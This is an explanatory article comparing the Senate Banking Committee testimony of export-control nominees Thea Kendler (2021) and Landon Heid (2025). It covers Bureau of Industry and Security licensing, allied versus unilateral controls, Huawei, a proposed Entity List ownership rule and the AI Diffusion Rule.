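# What Thea Kendler and Landon Heid told the Senate Banking Committee about export controls

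## The office, the two hearings and the surviving record

The Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration oversees the licensing of sensitive American exports, including advanced computer chips, the machines that make them, and other goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The post is in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that writes and enforces export controls and issues export licenses. The President nominates the assistant secretary, and the Senate votes after a Banking Committee hearing. Thea Kendler, President Biden's nominee, testified on September 21, 2021, and the Senate confirmed her. Landon Heid, President Trump's nominee, testified on April 10, 2025, and Trump withdrew the nomination that September. Between the two hearings, the Biden administration placed controls on advanced semiconductor technology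 going to China, so Heid took questions about rules that did not exist when Kendler testified.

### The bureau and its officials

BIS decides which American goods are too sensitive to ship abroad. Senator Pat Toomey, then the committee's senior Republican, told the nominees in his *Opening Statement* (2021) that this gives the bureau the power to reshape the supply chains of entire industries. The bureau's main authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, and its rules are in the Export Administration Regulations. Jeremy Pelter, then BIS's acting head, described the system to a congressional commission on China thirteen days before Kendler's hearing (*Prepared Statement of Jeremy Pelter*, 2021). A control can apply to a technology, a country, or a particular organisation or use. BIS also helps screen foreign investments, surveys defence supply chains, and investigates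 under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law whether imports threaten national security, which is why part of the 2021 hearing was about tariffs.

The U.S. Code's *Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security* provision makes the head of BIS, an Under Secretary, responsible for carrying out ECRA's functions. Kendler and Heid were both nominated to work under this official, who has the final say inside the bureau. In 2021 the nominee for Under Secretary was Alan Estevez, a former Pentagon official who testified beside Kendler. The trade newsletter WTTL reported in *Marketing Firm Pays $19 Million to Settle FCPA Charges* (2021) that Estevez set out the bureau's priorities at the hearing. By the time Heid testified, the Senate had already confirmed Jeffrey Kessler as Under Secretary.

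The assistant secretary's role is narrower. In the Senate Banking Committee's *These Nominees Are Prepared to Protect U.S. Interests at Home and Abroad* (2021), Chairman Sherrod Brown described it as overseeing the export licensing system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Thea Kendler* biography says the role also includes leading the technical staff who control exports, analysing the controls' effects, supporting the defence industrial base, and chairing the committee that settles licensing disputes between departments.

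Export Administration does work such as choosing which countries a control covers, defining the controlled items and drafting exemptions. For example, in November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. BIS exempted chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if they meet reporting requirements.

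BIS has a separate Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, who is mainly responsible for catching people who break the rules. Matthew Axelrod held that post when he briefed the Banking Committee on efforts to keep American technology from China (*Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, 2023). In *Questions for Mr. David Peters* (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren told Peters, the nominee for the post, that stopping the diversion of controlled items was core to the role. Pelter listed BIS's enforcement powers, which include searches, seizures, criminal investigations, checks on foreign buyers and orders that strip offenders of export privileges. In 2021 the bureau could also impose an administrative penalty of $311,562 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

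The division between licensing and enforcement limited what Kendler or Heid could promise. A nominee for Export Administration could not credibly pledge a number of prosecutions or inspections. The licensing chief still has real influence over evasion, because licensing and enforcement staff share information inside BIS and a badly drafted rule is hard to enforce. When Warren asked about Western goods reaching Russia through third countries, Heid (2025), in *Questions for Mr. Landon Heid*, offered to review licensing policies, which was clearly within the job, and to explore ways to address unauthorised re-exports.

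### How a licence application moves

An American company that wants to sell chipmaking equipment to a factory in China must first work out whether the sale needs a licence. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. The Commerce Control List describes the controlled items. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. Pelter put the number of Chinese entities on it at around 420 in September 2021. A further 73 Chinese organisations appeared on a Military End-User List, which requires a licence for a wide range of items.

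The Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) extends US controls to certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology or equipment. BIS widened it in August 2020 for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Kendler (2021), in *Questions for Ms. Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, explained that a foreign product can fall under the widened rule in two ways. It may be the direct product of certain software or technology under BIS jurisdiction, or it may be made with equipment that is itself the direct product of certain American technology or software. A chip from an Asian factory that uses such equipment can therefore need an American licence before it goes to Huawei, even if no American company takes part in the sale.

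Once the exporter applies, BIS's licensing officers check the item's classification and whether the transaction fits the regulations. For dual-use goods going to China, they generally consider, among other things, the risk that the item will end up in military hands and whether the recipient could use it to violate human rights. They also consider intelligence and concerns from BIS's investigators. Other departments then review the application. Kendler said that Commerce, Defense, State and Energy all review applications for exports to Huawei.

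The reviewers apply the licensing policy that the regulations set for the item and buyer. In 2021, the policy for exports of crime-control, military and spacecraft items to China was denial. For most Chinese organisations on the Entity List, it was a presumption of denial, meaning that the government refuses an application unless the applicant shows good reason to approve it. Reviewers judge other applications case by case, without that presumption. A single customer can fall under more than one policy. As Kendler understood the Huawei rules in 2021, reviewers considered applications case by case if the items supported equipment below the 5G level, such as 4G and 3G, and applied a presumption of denial to everything else.

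If Defense wants to refuse a sale that Commerce would allow, the case goes to an interdepartmental Operating Committee. Commerce seems to have had the most power there in 2021, judging by a proposal that WTTL reported that September. Representative Michael McCaul wanted the committee to decide licences by majority vote, with one vote for each of the four departments, "rather than Commerce deciding by itself". The amendment did not pass the House. The Assistant Secretary for Export Administration chairs the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which sits above the Operating Committee. In that role, the assistant secretary's own view of risk can most directly affect a particular shipment.

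Outsiders see little of the licensing process because ECRA protects information about licence applications from disclosure, although Kendler noted that BIS honours properly submitted requests from the chair or ranking member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction. A nominee's testimony is therefore one of the few public statements of how that person plans to use the office.

### When the law favours acting alone

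ECRA also contains a policy on when the government should create controls, and senators questioned both nominees about it. Countries coordinate multilateral controls through standing international regimes. The United States belongs to four, which cover conventional arms and dual-use goods, missile technology, chemical and biological weapons, and nuclear items. Plurilateral controls come from a smaller group of like-minded countries, and unilateral controls from one country alone. In the policy, Congress called multilateral controls the most effective and said that unilateral controls on items "widely available from foreign sources" generally do less to stop a buyer. It also said the government should limit unilateral controls to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests. This policy discourages unilateral controls but does not forbid them, so an assistant secretary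 has considerable discretion.

The reasoning depends on foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer can get a comparable item from a supplier outside US control. If so, the target still receives the goods and the American firm loses revenue that would have paid for research. Pelter's example was satellites. In 1999 the United States began to treat commercial spacecraft items as munitions, while other countries kept them under looser dual-use rules. The American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005. In a later BIS study, companies estimated they had lost between $988 million and $2 billion in sales opportunities from 2009 to 2012. Those estimates come from firms with an interest in lighter rules, and the fall in market share may have had other causes too. Still, some firms reported that foreign customers were designing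 American parts out of their products, which is how one would expect the controls to reduce sales.

### Two careers

Kendler had spent two decades in export-control law. In *Opening Statement of Thea Dwosh Rozman Kendler*, Kendler (2021) described starting in private practice in September 2001, then spending ten years in the office of BIS's chief counsel and seven as a national security prosecutor at the Justice Department. Kendler took particular pride in charging Huawei with operating as a criminal enterprise, stealing trade secrets and defrauding financial institutions. Freifeld (2021) reported for Reuters in *Biden nominates Huawei prosecutor for key China export post* that the case also covered Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou. Three days after the hearing, Meng reached an agreement with the Justice Department that allowed her to return to China.

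Heid (2025), in *Prepared Statement of Landon J. Heid*, described five years as a US diplomat, including time at the embassy in Beijing during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, followed by a staff job on the House Select Committee on China. A biography published by PLI, a legal education organisation, also lists a posting to the State Department's China coordination office, where Heid covered export controls and technology competition. Reuters' Karen Freifeld called Heid a "China hawk" who had helped set the House committee's technology policy. Heid therefore knew export controls as part of strategy towards China, whereas Kendler had advised the bureau on its own regulations and later prosecuted export-control crimes.

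### What survives of the testimony

Each nominee gave a prepared statement, answered questions at the hearing, and replied in writing to questions for the record, which senators send afterward. The prepared statements are short and general. They show what each nominee chose to emphasize before facing any questions.

Spoken answers come closest to testing a nominee, but they are the hardest part of the record to recover. The official print of the 2021 hearing is the Senate Banking Committee's *Nominations of Alan F. Estevez, Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), a 104-page volume numbered S. Hrg. 117-317. Kendler's spoken remarks on unilateral controls, however, come from two press accounts that differ. A Bloomberg story carried by Air Freight News reported that Kendler "wouldn't hesitate to impose unilateral controls, if necessary" to keep technology from human-rights abusers. WTTL tied the remark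 to Xinjiang, where China has detained Uyghurs en masse, and left out "if necessary". The omission matters because ECRA puts so much emphasis on necessity.

The spoken record is less complete for 2025, and no printed volume of the hearing appears to be public. Heid was one of six nominees that day and the only one for BIS, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Qualifications of Trump Administration, Financial Regulator Nominees* (2025). The source for Heid's spoken remarks on subsidiaries of listed companies, Hong Kong and a daily "battle" over technology is a single news report, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Nominee Suggests 50% Rule for Entity List* (2025). It quotes him directly on the main points but gives only parts of the exchanges.

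The written answers are the fullest record but the least personal. Kendler had until a week after the hearing to reply to 34 numbered questions from four senators, 26 of them from Toomey. Toomey's last question was who had helped with the answers. Kendler replied that she had "actively participated" in the drafting, with assistance from Commerce staff and other agencies. That help is evident in the answer on technologies already in production, which repeats a sentence from Pelter's testimony earlier that month almost word for word, and Pelter's "we believe" that changes in such controls need careful calibration has become "I believe". The answers are therefore good evidence of the department's position in September 2021 and weaker evidence of Kendler's own. Many describe existing policy as Kendler understood it from public information, without promising to keep it.

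Heid's written answers respond to 24 numbered questions from Warren, and most are one or two sentences long. Warren did not ask who had helped draft them, so it is unclear how much of the wording is his own. When she asked what steps he would take to reinforce controls on chipmaking equipment after Huawei's advances, he wrote that Huawei must not be able to use American technology for gains that harm national security, but he named no steps.

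## Kendler in 2021: controls coordinated with allies

Kendler's central claim was that export controls work best when allies impose them too. If an ally adopts the same control, a Chinese buyer has fewer other suppliers, and neither country's companies gain sales from the other's restrictions. In her prepared statement, Kendler said controls are more effective when countries develop and amplify them "through multilateral regimes and plurilateral agreements".

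Kendler told the committee that the United States "can and should lead in export controls" because it had an innovative capitalist economy and had worked with allies for decades. She wanted BIS to keep American technology from foreign militaries and other harmful users, and also to maintain and advance the country's "strategic technological edge". The second aim is a reason to be selective, because controls that make American companies lose customers can slow the research that keeps those companies ahead.

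### The order of preference

Toomey asked Kendler in writing whether she would work with allies, "particularly governments with semiconductor suppliers", and persuade them to restrict the same buyers and uses that BIS did. Kendler began with ECRA's policy that the United States should coordinate controls through the multilateral regimes and focus on core technologies that could be used to seriously threaten it or its allies. Where the regimes could not achieve American objectives, she said, BIS should work with a group of like-minded countries. The regimes generally decide by consensus, so one reluctant member can hold up a control that a smaller group could adopt quickly. She also supported the export-control working group of the new US-EU Trade and Technology Council and direct talks with countries that supply sensitive technologies.

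Kendler wrote that any control the United States imposed alone should directly address an important security or foreign policy concern, and that BIS should fall back on such controls when it could not get effective ones with other countries.

Kendler proposed to ask fairly little of allies. She would share information with them, seek an understanding on how to review licences for various technologies, and try to have them take BIS's lists of suspect parties into account. Toomey had asked for similar controls on the same buyers, but an allied official could take an American list into account and still approve the sale.

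The approach also depends on allies being willing to cooperate. The council was due to hold its first meeting on September 29, eight days after the hearing. WTTL reported that the meeting had almost been prevented by French anger over AUKUS, the military partnership that gave Australia a submarine deal at France's expense. Toomey raised another source of friction, the Section 232 tariffs on steel and aluminium, which he wanted the administration to remove. Kendler replied that the government should use Section 232 carefully. She said the administration was reviewing the measures and working with the European Union on excess metal capacity, but did not say whether the tariffs should be removed.

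### When she would act alone

At the hearing, Kendler sounded more willing to act without allies than she did in writing. WTTL reported that, on Xinjiang, she said BIS would use all its tools to scrutinise licence applications and "wouldn't hesitate" to impose unilateral controls.

The two positions are compatible. Human rights are a foreign policy concern, so they can meet Kendler's first condition for a unilateral control, and the "if necessary" in the version that Air Freight News carried allows for the second. In her spoken answer, her aim was to keep American technology from human-rights abusers, and allied agreement is less important for that. A control can achieve this aim even if a police force buys its surveillance equipment elsewhere, but if BIS wants to stop the police from obtaining such equipment at all, a foreign supplier can defeat the control by selling a substitute. Estevez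 agreed that BIS should be prepared to act alone, but added that it would "have to balance risks in doing that".

In his written questions, Toomey warned of one of those risks. If the United States alone tightly restricted goods that perhaps no other country supplied, he wrote, research and eventually production could move offshore. He said very restrictive American controls had contributed to robust foreign competition in fields such as machine tools, the commercial use of space and commercial thermal imaging.

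This problem differs from ordinary foreign availability. When the United States is the only supplier, a control can work well at first. But foreign customers who can't count on American supply have a reason to pay for a substitute, and companies have a reason to do new work where American rules don't apply. Over time, the control can create foreign competitors that make it ineffective.

Kendler answered by agreeing with ECRA's passage on unilateral controls over items that are widely available abroad, but Toomey had described the opposite case. She then said unilateral controls should meet two conditions: they address an important security or foreign policy concern, and no effective joint control is available. These conditions would rule out many careless controls, but they would not require BIS to estimate how soon foreign rivals might appear. A control could therefore meet both and still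 push research offshore.

### Emerging and foundational technologies

Her answers on new technologies came closer to Toomey's concern, because there the law does require the government to consider the effect on American research. ECRA tells it to identify and control "emerging" technologies, which are still developing, and "foundational" ones, which are already in production. Toomey had said in his opening statement that he expected the nominees to make this a priority, and Kendler promised to do so. She cited the three matters that section 1758 of ECRA requires the departments to take into account:

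- the development of these technologies in foreign countries;
- the effect that export controls may have on their development in the United States;
- how effective the controls would be in limiting their spread to foreign countries.

These criteria can conflict. Suppose American companies are far ahead of foreign ones in a new kind of sensor. A control would probably keep the sensor from other countries for a while, which favours imposing it. But if the companies need foreign sales to finance development, the control may also slow their progress. Kendler did not say how she would weigh the two effects.

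Foundational technologies are already in production, Kendler wrote, so foreign companies often make them too, and a new unilateral control would be less effective. Some candidates for new controls may be items that the multilateral regimes once controlled and later released, often because countries outside the regimes were selling them widely. For those reasons, she wrote, changes to the controls should be "carefully calibrated".

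The argument is strongest for goods with many producers outside the regimes, because the buyer would have other suppliers even under a joint control. It is weaker for a technology made by only a few companies, all in the United States or allied countries. In that case, her own order of preference favors a joint control.

Toomey also asked why, three years after ECRA became law, BIS had done nothing on foundational technologies beyond requesting public comments in August 2020. Kendler said she had not worked at BIS since the law passed and lacked the information for a complete judgment. That was true, but she had spent ten years as a lawyer in the bureau's counsel's office and could presumably have given a partial judgment.

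Vacancies may have contributed to the delay. Brown (2022) told a hearing the following July that Congress had just fully confirmed BIS's leadership for the first time since ECRA passed, but did not connect this to the delay. The bureau had done more on emerging technologies, announcing controls on about 40 of them by January 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Drafting Foundational Tech Rules, Prioritizing Multilateral Controls, New BIS Official Says* (2022). Kendler, who had taken office by then, said the first foundational rule was close.

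Kendler said she had "no reason to doubt" that BIS had the technical expertise for the work. She said the bureau should also find experts elsewhere in government.

### Huawei

The Trump administration had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, as the South China Morning Post's *Joe Biden's nominee for key China export post* noted. At the hearing, Estevez said he expected the company to stay on the list and promised to look at whether it was using Honor, a phone business it had sold, to get around the restrictions.

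Although Kendler had helped prosecute Huawei, her written answers on the company stayed close to published policy. Toomey asked what would make her more or less likely to approve an export to Huawei. Kendler restated the existing policy, which was case-by-case review for items below the 5G level, such as a part for a 4G base station, and a presumption of denial for the rest. She did not say which facts would decide a 4G case.

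Her description of the easier category could also be read to include components that work in both 4G and 5G equipment. Estevez (2021), in *Questions for Mr. Alan F. Estevez*, gave an almost identical answer but limited the category to items that support equipment "at only below the 5G level". The department probably supplied much of the wording, since the two nominees' replies on the ECRA criteria and on foundational technologies also match nearly word for word.

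Senator Tim Scott asked whether the Foreign Direct Product Rule had been effective in cutting Huawei off from critical technology and in preventing the spread of its 5G equipment in partner countries. Kendler wrote that BIS had widened the rule in August 2020 to require a licence for many foreign-made items in transactions involving Huawei. She called the rule "an important tool" and promised to work to ensure that companies complied with it. She did not say whether Huawei had lost access to technology or whether partner countries had bought less of its equipment.

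That gap mattered because some senators already wanted to use the rule more widely, and evidence of how well it had worked on Huawei would have helped anyone deciding whether to do so. In October 2021, Reuters reported that Senator Tom Cotton was holding up the vote on Estevez (Alper and Freifeld 2021). Cotton and Senator Bill Hagerty signed a letter asking Estevez to consider extending the rule, which then applied only to Huawei, to other blacklisted Chinese companies.

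The rule also complicates Kendler's preference for working with allies. It reduces foreign availability by applying American law to factories in other countries, including allied ones, whether or not their governments have adopted the same control. It can therefore achieve some of what a joint control would, but allies may resent it. Kendler endorsed both the rule and the allied approach without discussing how they would work together.

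### Penalties and military-civil fusion

Toomey pointed out that Kendler had prosecuted several Iran sanctions cases, including Huawei's, and asked whether the United States needed stronger enforcement tools or penalties. She wrote about outreach instead, saying that an informed exporting community was critical to effective controls and that the government had to work with companies to spot risks and with allies to amplify its efforts. Outreach is a reasonable way to prevent accidental violations, but it does less to stop front companies that know the law and evade it. Toomey raised front companies in a separate question about Iran, and Kendler promised to use all of BIS's tools and to draw on intelligence and other agencies. She did not say in either answer whether existing penalties were high enough.

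Scott asked Kendler what quantitative and qualitative benchmarks she would set to deal with military-civil fusion, China's policy of directing civilian technology to military use. The policy complicates licensing because a reviewer learns little by confirming that a Chinese buyer is civilian if the buyer may later have to share the technology with the military. Kendler replied that she was "deeply concerned" about China diverting civilian items to military uses, running illicit procurement networks and stealing intellectual property. She promised to use BIS's powers under ECRA while strengthening American innovation, but set no benchmarks.

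### Chips in a shortage

The senators' written questions about semiconductors were mostly about supply. Car and appliance makers could not get enough chips. Two days after the hearing, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told the industry that "the situation seems to be getting worse", WTTL reported. Toomey asked what role BIS should have if Congress funded the CHIPS Act, a proposed $52 billion programme to strengthen American chip supply. Kendler said she would use the bureau's powers to help review risks in the chip supply chain, and would work with the rest of the Commerce Department to carry out any investments Congress authorised.

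Senator Kyrsten Sinema, who was trying to expand chip manufacturing in Arizona, asked how export controls could help resolve the disruptions and support domestic production without neglecting national security. Kendler promised to protect "cutting-edge semiconductor technology" and to support the President's task force on supply chains. She did not explain how export controls would get more chips to car factories, and it is hard to see how they could do so quickly.

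BIS's power to gather information was more relevant. On September 24, three days after the hearing, BIS asked chip designers, manufacturers, suppliers and users to describe bottlenecks and inconsistent demand signals, and to reply by November 8. Raimondo had complained of not knowing "who is overordering or who is not supplying at the levels expected". Kendler quoted the notice to Sinema and said she looked forward to reviewing the responses.

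### Standards bodies and industry

Kendler was willing to allow some contact with Huawei, which was on the Entity List, for work on technical standards. Standards bodies decide how equipment from different manufacturers works together, and Huawei took part in some of them. A 2020 BIS rule let companies release certain technology to Huawei without a licence if the purpose was to develop or revise a standard. But confusion remained, and Toomey cited reports that Nokia had suspended its work in the O-RAN Alliance, a group developing open standards for mobile networks, because some participants had been added to the Entity List. He worried that American companies would also hold back and leave Chinese competitors to set global standards.

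Kendler agreed that participation by American and allied companies in standards work was important to national security. She said that the 2020 exemption covered only low-level technology, that Commerce was preparing a clarification, and that to her knowledge no one had faced export penalties over standards work. Her answer reflected her concern for technological leadership, since a broad ban on sharing technology with Huawei could have weakened American influence over the standards its competitors would use.

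Kendler made her firmest commitments to industry in answer to two questions from Toomey. He asked whether she would consult businesses and keep an open dialogue with them, and whether, "except in extraordinary circumstances", she would give them a chance to comment and enough notice to comply. She answered "Yes" to both. Toomey's exception left BIS free to move quickly when it thought advance notice would let buyers stockpile.

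### What Congress could see

WTTL headlined its account of the hearing "BIS Nominees Commit to Nothing but Cooperation with Congress", but Kendler's written commitments to cooperate had conditions. Toomey asked her to answer yes or no on whether she would respond to his information requests fully and on time, and make herself and her staff available to testify. She said she would "work diligently to respond", consistent with the executive branch's constitutional and legal obligations.

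Kendler read section 1761(h) of ECRA to mean that Toomey, as a ranking member, could obtain protected licensing information with a proper request, but that other members could not do so on their own authority.

Scott made a broader request, for regular, voluntary reports on licensing decisions, technology controls and Entity List additions. Toomey wanted quarterly classified summaries of technology control decisions or, failing that, some other measure of BIS's progress. Kendler told both senators she would respond to requests, but she neither agreed to send reports unprompted nor suggested a measure of progress. The committee would therefore need some idea of what to ask for. That same month Representative McCaul proposed an amendment requiring BIS to report every quarter on licences it had approved or denied for Chinese companies on the Entity List, but the House did not pass it.

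### Before the AI chip controls

Artificial intelligence does not appear in Kendler's prepared statement, her written answers or the senators' written questions to her. It may have come up in the spoken testimony, since WTTL lists emerging technologies among the hearing's subjects without specifying which. The hearing took place about a year before BIS imposed its October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, so Kendler's written answers on semiconductors dealt with the shortage, domestic manufacturing and protecting American technology in general.

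## Heid in 2025: closing China's routes to American technology

Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools were already in force when Heid testified in April 2025, and he spoke mostly about how China gets such technology anyway. He argued that China is constantly trying many routes, including subsidiaries, smuggling and remote access to computers, and that BIS should change its controls as fast as China finds ways around them. Export Compliance Daily reported that he wanted the bureau to fight a "continuous battle every single day".

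### The case for constant pressure

In his prepared statement, Heid said Xi Jinping had called on China to occupy the "commanding heights" of science and technology. He named two policies that serve this aim: military-civil fusion and "dual circulation", a plan to rely more on China's own market and suppliers. He considered China's pursuit of AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and advanced semiconductors a profound threat, because whichever nation dominated those technologies would shape the world's economic and technological order. He said that arguably no agency was more central to that competition than BIS.

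If the stakes are that high, losing technology matters much more than losing export sales. Heid reasoned this way in his written answers, where he called BIS "a national security agency" and said it should promote security while preventing "undue economic harm". He said it should consider competitiveness and jobs, but not where doing so would jeopardise security.

Chinese buyers can often evade export controls faster than BIS can update them. A buyer can set up a new company or find a new reseller, and BIS then has to notice, consult other departments and publish a rule. If the rule comes a year late, the buyer keeps whatever it bought in the meantime. Warren asked Heid to commit to updating the controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing at least once a year. Heid replied that the United States had been "too slow" and that the controls needed frequent updates, but he did not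 accept the yearly minimum.

Heid also wrote that whenever China gained access to the most critical American technologies, "licitly or illicitly", the government had to analyse whether to impose or strengthen controls. Even a legal sale would be a reason for review. He said officials should consider whether China could buy an item elsewhere or make it at home, which could count against a control. But he proposed no regular search for controls that had stopped working, so his approach would probably add more controls than it removed over time.

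Heid presented all this as a continuation of bipartisan policy. He said Trump had imposed sweeping controls on Huawei in his first term, and the Biden administration had "followed his lead" with similar controls on advanced semiconductor technology. Both administrations did restrict China's access to American technology, but Biden's controls were much broader because they applied to a whole country rather than one company. Heid said there was "much more work to be done" and cited Trump's new trade policy, which called for closing loopholes in export controls.

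### Subsidiaries and the 50 percent rule

Heid's most concrete proposal was to apply Entity List restrictions automatically to the subsidiaries of listed companies. As things stood, he said, a company could tell the Commerce Department, "That's my Malaysian entity. You didn't put it on the Entity List."

Suppose a Chinese company on the Entity List owned all of a Malaysian company that was not on the list, and the Malaysian company ordered American chip-testing equipment. BIS guidance treated subsidiaries as "legally distinct" from their parents, so the parent's listing did not mean the exporter needed a licence. Unless some other control applied, the exporter could ship the equipment, and the subsidiary could use it in Malaysia to its parent's benefit.

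The subsidiary could not lawfully act as a front for its parent and pass the equipment on to China. BIS encouraged exporters to take extra care with affiliates of listed companies, but it might learn of a transfer only after it had happened. BIS could then add the subsidiary to the list, but the parent could set up another one.

Heid wanted to copy a rule of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that administers sanctions. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons Whose Property* (2014), sanctions that freeze a company's property also apply to any entity in which it owns 50 percent or more, even if OFAC has never listed that entity. OFAC adds together the stakes of different sanctioned owners, so two sanctioned companies with 25 percent each are enough. Indirect ownership also counts. If a sanctioned company owns half of a second company, which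 owns half of a third, the sanctions apply to the third, although the first company's effective share in it is only a quarter.

Under such a rule for the Entity List, the exporter in the Malaysian example would have to find out who owned the buyer. The sale would need the same licence as a sale to the Chinese parent, and applications for that licence are usually reviewed under a presumption of denial. The parent could not avoid the requirement by registering a second subsidiary, and BIS would not have to find and list each one.

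Heid called this "a simple fix you could do relatively quickly". It is fairly simple for BIS to write but gives exporters much more work. BIS adopted a version in September 2025 and later suspended it. It described the burdens in *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). Checking ownership can take longer than checking a list of names, especially when the records are not public. The government's screening list would no longer show every restricted buyer, and an exporter could be liable even for an honest mistake. BIS expected the transition to be easier because companies should already have been checking ownership to comply with OFAC's rule.

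Evaders can also plan around a fixed threshold. A listed company could keep 49 percent of a subsidiary, sell the rest to a friendly investor and still choose the directors. OFAC urges caution with such companies but does not restrict them automatically. BIS's version treated a significant minority stake as a warning sign that required further checks. The rule would still make evasion harder, since the parent would have to give up its majority or hide it.

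Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, already supported the idea. Before the Senate confirmed Kessler as head of BIS, she had asked him about ending the "whack-a-mole" use of the Entity List, including by automatically covering all subsidiaries and affiliates. In written answers the committee published, Kessler promised only to review how BIS drew up the list and to consider ways to make it more effective. Heid went further toward what Warren wanted than Kessler, his prospective boss, had.

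### DeepSeek and Hong Kong

Heid made the proposal in reply to Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. Banks was concerned that the Chinese startup DeepSeek had obtained controlled Nvidia chips through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore and used them to develop its new AI model.

The next week, leaders of the House Select Committee on China, where Heid had worked, asked Nvidia about customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Claims Journal (2025) reported that lawmakers, citing the analytics firm SemiAnalysis, said DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia processors and might have got around export controls to get them. Nvidia said it followed the government's directions "to the letter". Chinese companies could legally buy some Nvidia models, so the 60,000 figure does not show how many chips were smuggled.

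A 50 percent rule would address only part of what worried Banks. It would cover a Malaysian buyer that belongs to a listed Chinese company, but not an independent trader in Singapore who secretly resells chips to China, because no listed company owns the trader. Such a resale may well be illegal already, and stopping it depends mainly on inspections and investigations by BIS's enforcement side.

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, raised Hong Kong's growing role in helping China and other adversaries evade the controls. In November 2024 the House committee had called Hong Kong a "global leader" in importing banned Western technology and re-exporting it to Russia. Heid promised to "hit the ground running" on the problem.

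### The AI Diffusion Rule

Ricketts also wanted to work with Heid on alternatives to the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last week. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that the rule extended licence requirements for advanced chips to many more countries. It exempted buyers in a group of close allies and partners, as well as small orders almost everywhere. For most other countries, BIS would presume approval until the country's purchases reached a set quantity of chips, then deny further applications. The rule kept the existing presumption of denial for countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

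A company that wanted to build data centres around the world could apply for a single authorisation, but BIS would limit where the company put its chips. If an American company with this authorisation had 100,000 controlled chips, it would have to keep at least 50,000 in the United States and at least 75,000 in the United States and certain allied and partner countries combined. It could put no more than 7,000 in any other single country.

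The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models. It initially applied to models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. It exempted models with publicly available weights, and closed models less powerful than the best of them.

Ricketts told Heid he shared the AI diffusion rule's goals but objected to its "arbitrary purchase limits" and slow licensing for about 150 countries. That week he led a letter from seven Republican senators urging the Commerce Secretary to withdraw and replace the rule before the May 15 compliance date. In the letter, printed in Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the senators complained that the top tier included only 18 countries and excluded Israel. They expected second-tier countries to buy cheap Chinese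 substitutes or develop their own AI technology outside American control.

This argument from foreign availability depends on how soon China could export enough good chips. The letter also overstated the rule's severity by saying that only top-tier countries would have access to American technology. Second-tier countries could still buy it, up to their limits.

Loosening those limits would have made Heid's task harder, because the more chips a country can import, the more might be diverted to China. According to Freifeld, the House committee he worked for had backed a strong global licensing regime for AI that January. Warren asked Heid in writing whether the government should use export controls to restrict the spread of AI technologies, including the most advanced chips. He answered that the Chinese Communist Party was the actor most dedicated to getting American AI technology, "whether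 through smuggling or third-country carve outs", and that the rules had to address this. He did not say whether he would keep the Diffusion Rule. Kessler had told Warren that he had concerns about the rule and would look for something less burdensome. On May 7, the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2025) welcomed the administration's plan to rescind the rule.

### Acting first, then persuading allies

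In his prepared statement, Heid said the United States did not have all the world's most advanced technologies and would need other countries' help to deny China critical goods. In his written answers, however, he said unilateral controls were warranted when exports posed "a serious or unique threat to national security", and that the United States would then have to engage strongly with allies to get them to match the controls.

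Acting in that order makes sense because long negotiations give a buyer time to stockpile, but the risk is that allies will not follow. Heid wrote that a unilateral control might be unwarranted if the foreign alternative was more advanced than the American product and the control brought negligible benefits. This exception is narrower than ECRA's caution about widely available items, which could apply even if the foreign tool was only as good as the American one.

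Warren asked Heid what he would do about "backfilling", in which allied companies increase their sales to customers that the United States has restricted. Heid said Washington should encourage its partners in the export-control regimes to honour their "no-undercut" obligations, which discourage one member from approving a sale that another has refused. He said he would also consider other tools, including tariffs. Kessler had been blunter, answering "Yes" when Warren asked whether tariffs had a role in pressing countries to stop such sales.

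Tariffs might work on an ally that values its exports to the United States more than its sales to China, but they could also use up the goodwill that joint controls depend on. Warren complained in her opening statement that Trump had put massive tariffs on "pretty much every country in the world". An ally already facing tariffs for other reasons may have less to fear from a new threat, unless Washington offers to lower them in return for cooperation.

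### Huawei, CXMT and remote access

Heid gave less specific answers to Warren's questions about particular companies. Huawei had used American technology to make 7-nanometre chips, an advanced generation, but Heid named no steps to strengthen the controls on chipmaking equipment. Kessler had at least pointed to a measure he thought worked, the first Trump administration's controls on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

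Warren also asked whether Heid would consider putting ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese maker of memory chips, on the Entity List and applying the Foreign Direct Product Rule to it. She worried that its growth would help China develop advanced AI for military use. Heid wrote that any Chinese company seeking advanced American technology, or making advances in technologies that enable AI, "should be subject to intense scrutiny". That description could cover much of China's technology industry, and Heid did not say what he would do about CXMT.

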